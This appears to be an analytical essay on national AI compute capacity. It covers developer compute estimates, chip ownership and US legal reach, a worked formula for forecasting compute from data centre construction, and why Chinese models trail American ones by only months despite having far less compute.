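OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference.

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
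| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

Together they used 6.1 million H100e, or about 38% of the 16 million in operation. The rest served other cloud customers, smaller developers and older uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The OpenAI estimate is probably the most reliable, because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 to 0.6 GW during 2024 and reached 1.9 GW by the end of the following year. Its compute grew about 17-fold in those two years, almost entirely in buildings owned by other companies.

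A developer's compute can also jump without any construction. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic had been using. The chips stayed in the US under the same owner, so the country's totals did not change.

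There are no comparable figures for Chinese developers, because Epoch AI (2026) has so far covered only American ones. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as China's whole AI industry. That is about right for compute located in China, which ChinaTalk puts at 1.8 million H100e. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which brings their total to 2.8 million H100e, 60% more than OpenAI has.

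#### Governments

A government normally has legal authority over what happens on its territory. It can also claim authority over its own companies' conduct abroad, so an American-run data centre in Europe may have to obey two governments. Richardson and colleagues combine the two kinds of claim to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government might reach:

54% in the US + 46% elsewhere × 48% run by American companies ≈ 76%

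The 54% is Synergy Research Group's figure for hyperscale data centres of all kinds, which is too low for AI. Starting instead from Epoch AI's 72%, and assuming that American companies run none of China's 10%, gives:

72% + 18% × 56% ≈ 82%

If American companies also run all the AI projects with no identified operator, the figure is 87%. Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country, so a legal claim alone does not guarantee it.

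Export controls probably reach further. Every AI project in the review that disclosed its processors uses ones designed by American companies. The November 2026 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster notes that it exempts shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters. The US can therefore influence both whether a future Malaysian data centre gets chips and who will own it.

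### How to forecast compute from construction

To forecast the compute on a country's soil, one can add the expected compute of each new site to what is already running:

Future compute = compute in place + sum over all sites of (IT power × chance of completion × H100e per MW) − retired chips

Two imaginary countries each have 100,000 H100e and have just started building a site with 1 GW of IT power. Each site has a 75% chance of completion, the share suggested earlier for capacity under construction. One country buys Nvidia chips and gets the same compute per megawatt as Colossus 2, while the other buys Huawei chips and gets the same as Horinger.

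The last term, for retired chips, is usually small. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the world's AI compute at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both countries followed that trend, chips they have had for more than two years provide 1 ÷ 3.3², or about 9%, of their present compute. These chips will be more than four years old when the new sites open in about two years. Retiring them removes roughly 10,000 H100e from each country's capacity.

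| | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in place | 100,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| Expected new IT power | 1,000 MW × 75% = 750 MW | 1,000 MW × 75% = 750 MW |
| Compute per megawatt | 1,175 H100e | 476 H100e |
| Expected new compute | 881,000 H100e | 357,000 H100e |
| Retired chips | −10,000 H100e | −10,000 H100e |
| Total | 971,000 H100e | 447,000 H100e |

The country with Nvidia chips ends up with 2.2 times as much compute as the country with Huawei chips from the same amount of construction. The Huawei country couldn't catch up by finishing more of its site. Even if it finished the whole site, it would add 476,000 H100 equivalents, while the Nvidia country would add 705,000 by finishing only 60% of its own.

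The real gap could be much wider, because sites that start now will open with 2028 chips. If American chips keep improving at their recent rate, the Nvidia site would have about 2,350 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI expects only about 274 for the Huawei building due to open at Horinger in early 2028. At those rates, the new Nvidia site would add 1.76 million H100e, almost nine times the 206,000 at the new Huawei site. This comparison somewhat understates Huawei's new chips, which are better at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests.

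#### How wrong can the forecast be?

Stargate Abilene allows a partial check of the formula. Someone who knew in mid-2024 that the site would have 824 MW of IT power by November 2026, and assumed it would use the H100s that were then standard, would have predicted:

824 MW × 820 H100e per MW ≈ 676,000 H100e

Epoch AI's estimate for the site is just over a million, so the forecast would have been about a third too low even if its power figure had been exactly right. Estimating IT power from satellite images adds further error, often up to a factor of 1.4. Together with uncertainty about completion, these errors could easily make a national forecast wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

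The formula also assumes that the country can get enough chips to fill its buildings. The site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, where DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, would have a capacity of about 1 GW and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At the power per chip that Epoch AI expects for the 950DT at Horinger, those 160,000 chips would need:

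160,000 × 1,780 W ≈ 285 MW of IT power

That would fill 28% to 40% of the site, depending on whether the 1 GW includes cooling. Filling the rest would take another 240,000 to 400,000 chips, and Huawei will make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. A forecast of China's AI capacity should therefore not assume more chips than Chinese companies can make, buy or smuggle, however many data centres they build.

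Chip supply is now uncertain in Southeast Asia too. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in the region. They add that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. A finished data hall in Johor would normally be almost certain to open, but may now stand empty unless its owner is American.

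### Do countries with more compute produce better models?

Construction broadly predicts a country's AI capacity. According to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the US and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They also have most of the world's AI chips, while Epoch AI found in May 2025 that Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in AI clusters. Poleg's figures leave out models with no estimate of training compute, but including them would be unlikely to put a third country at the same level.

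Malaysia is an exception. The Nusajaya campus alone has about 584,000 H100e of compute, nearly as much as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, yet no Malaysian developer is among the world's leaders. Data centres add little to a country's own AI development if foreign customers rent all the compute.

#### China's models are closer than its compute

The best Chinese models are much closer in performance to the American ones than one would expect from the compute figures. Most comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which users can access only through the developer or its partners.

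In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

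| Comparison with the leading closed models | Lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Best open models since January 2026, on average (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Open models on nine public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Open models on eight private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The four-month average comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test. Private tests, whose questions are secret, probably give a result closer to the true gap in general ability, because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. The gap could be even wider, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

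To compare these lags with the gap in compute, suppose that a country's models depended only on its total compute. China would match an American model once it had as much compute as the US had when that model came out. The US has about 7.2 times as much compute as China on its soil, and compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the predicted lag is:

log(7.2) ÷ log(3.3) ≈ 1.65 years, or about 20 months

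The measured lag of Chinese models is 3 to 10 months. Estimating the lag from national compute is crude, since no developer uses a whole country's chips, but it clearly overstates China's disadvantage in models by at least a factor of two.

#### Why is the gap in models so small?

Chinese developers use more compute than is located in China. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If rented and smuggled chips raise China's share of the world total from 10% to 14%, the predicted lag falls from 20 months to between 16 and 17, so this extra compute explains only a small part of the difference. ChinaTalk's estimate of 14%, or 2.8 million H100e, is uncertain, but ChinaTalk reached the same total in a separate estimate based on the compute required for Chinese models.

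Efficiency probably explains more. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. A developer a few months behind can skip many of those experiments because published papers and finished products show which ideas worked. It still needs enough compute for a good final run, but far less for everything else. Chip shortages also give Chinese developers a strong reason to use less compute in each run.

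Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, would have a similar effect. The American developer pays for most of the compute and the Chinese developer gets part of the benefit, which can't be seen by counting chips or buildings. Distillation is consistent with a steady lag of a few months, because a developer can copy only from models that are already available. But learning from published methods would produce the same lag, so we can't tell from the lag alone which matters more.

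Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index when it came out in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Amazon's Ergo also trails Kimi by about three months, although Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, so skill and priorities evidently matter too.

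The gap may not stay this small. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models continuously on user feedback. That would favour companies with many customers and enough compute to serve them. Interconnects sees the long-term outcome as more a question of economics than of ability.

#### Construction predicts use better than quality

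Construction in China is even weaker evidence about training than about total compute. According to Epoch AI, more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The newest Huawei sites may not change that soon, because DeepSeek intends to use its 160,000 Ascend chips to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). A new building in Inner Mongolia is therefore better evidence of how many people Chinese companies will be able to serve than of how good their next model will be.

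Revenue data support this distinction. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. That gap is much more in line with China's shortfall in compute than with its three-month lag in models. Low prices in China also reduce revenue, so revenue probably understates how much people use Chinese AI.

### How does construction compare with other indicators?

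Other indicators can answer questions that construction cannot, but most of them give less warning.

| Indicator | What it measures | Warning before the compute runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New power plants | Electricity that could supply data centres | Up to five years or more | Most of the power goes to other uses |
| Construction | Future compute on a country's soil | One to two years for first buildings, longer for whole campuses | Chips and users are often unknown |
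| Capital spending | What companies spend worldwide | Up to about a year | Rarely broken down by country |
| Chip imports | Chips arriving on a country's soil | One to two quarters, less the delay in publication | Re-exports and smuggling |
| Chip ownership | Which companies hold the chips | About a quarter at most | Many owners unidentified |
| Developers' compute | What AI developers actually use | None | Covers only five American developers |

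Publication delays matter as much as the order of events. In April 2026, Epoch AI published its estimates of ownership at the end of 2025. Its estimates of use at the end of 2025 followed in September. Its import figures for the first half of 2026 came out in late October, when many of the chips were probably already running. Satellite images of a building site, by contrast, can be available within days.

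New power plants are the earliest sign of a country's future AI capacity, but the least reliable. China added ten times as much generating capacity as the US in 2025 but has about a seventh as much compute. New plants are more informative where electricity is the main obstacle to adding compute, as in the US, especially if a plant will supply a particular data centre.

Capital spending is better for forecasting the world total. Hyperscalers have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys roughly 30% more compute each year. Together these give:

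1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times as much new compute each year

The computing power of chips sold has actually grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the method is reasonably accurate. But a company that reports $200 billion of spending seldom says how much will go to Texas and how much to Malaysia.

Chip imports provide the best check on construction, because they measure the same thing in a different way. 何 reports that 78% of the AI compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026 went to the US. Xie and colleagues, working from construction plans, expect the US to build 75% of the AI capacity added worldwide by 2030. The periods and units differ, but the similar results from two largely separate methods are reassuring. For China, the results differ by a factor of about two, and the error is very likely in the inventory of buildings.

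Import records also have serious errors. Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Much of the difference arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. If a server made in Taiwan reaches China through Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan records an export to Malaysia.

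The mismatch can still be useful. In 2026 the average server that China imported from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues also count more AI chips shipped by suppliers than they can trace to data centres outside China. Finding this gap requires data on both shipments and buildings. Economists at the Federal Reserve likewise look at both imports and planned clusters.

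### Is construction a good proxy?

The case for using construction to predict a country's AI capacity is that compute matters a lot and large sites are hard to hide. *A big lesson of my China visit* reports, after visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, that compute shortages are holding them back. Sites are also getting easier to spot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Few countries could build such a machine, and any that did would need years of visible work.

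Many companies can easily rent compute across borders today, so its location hardly matters to them. However, contracts keep these rental patterns fairly stable. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's future compute for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Analysts who know the tenants can therefore adjust a forecast based on buildings. The November 2026 rule also makes location matter more, because Chinese companies can no longer count on renting American chips in third countries.

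The most serious weakness of using construction to predict AI capacity is that a country can fill its buildings with poor chips or leave them empty. This makes construction a bad predictor of China's capacity. The problem matters less in the US, where developers can buy the best chips and usually fill a new hall quickly. For Malaysia and the UAE, the forecast depends mainly on American decisions about chip export licences.

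Even a good model needs compute each time someone uses it. Critics can also cite Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as evidence that a country with a tenth of the world's compute can almost match the leader, but the model does not let China serve as many users as American companies can, or run as many AI agents at once.

Open-weight models may make domestic compute more valuable. A country with plenty of chips but no leading developer can download and run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best closed models. For such a country, the number of chips it can keep for its own users matters more than whether it could have trained the model itself. Construction is a useful early guide to that number, unless foreign tenants have already reserved the chips.
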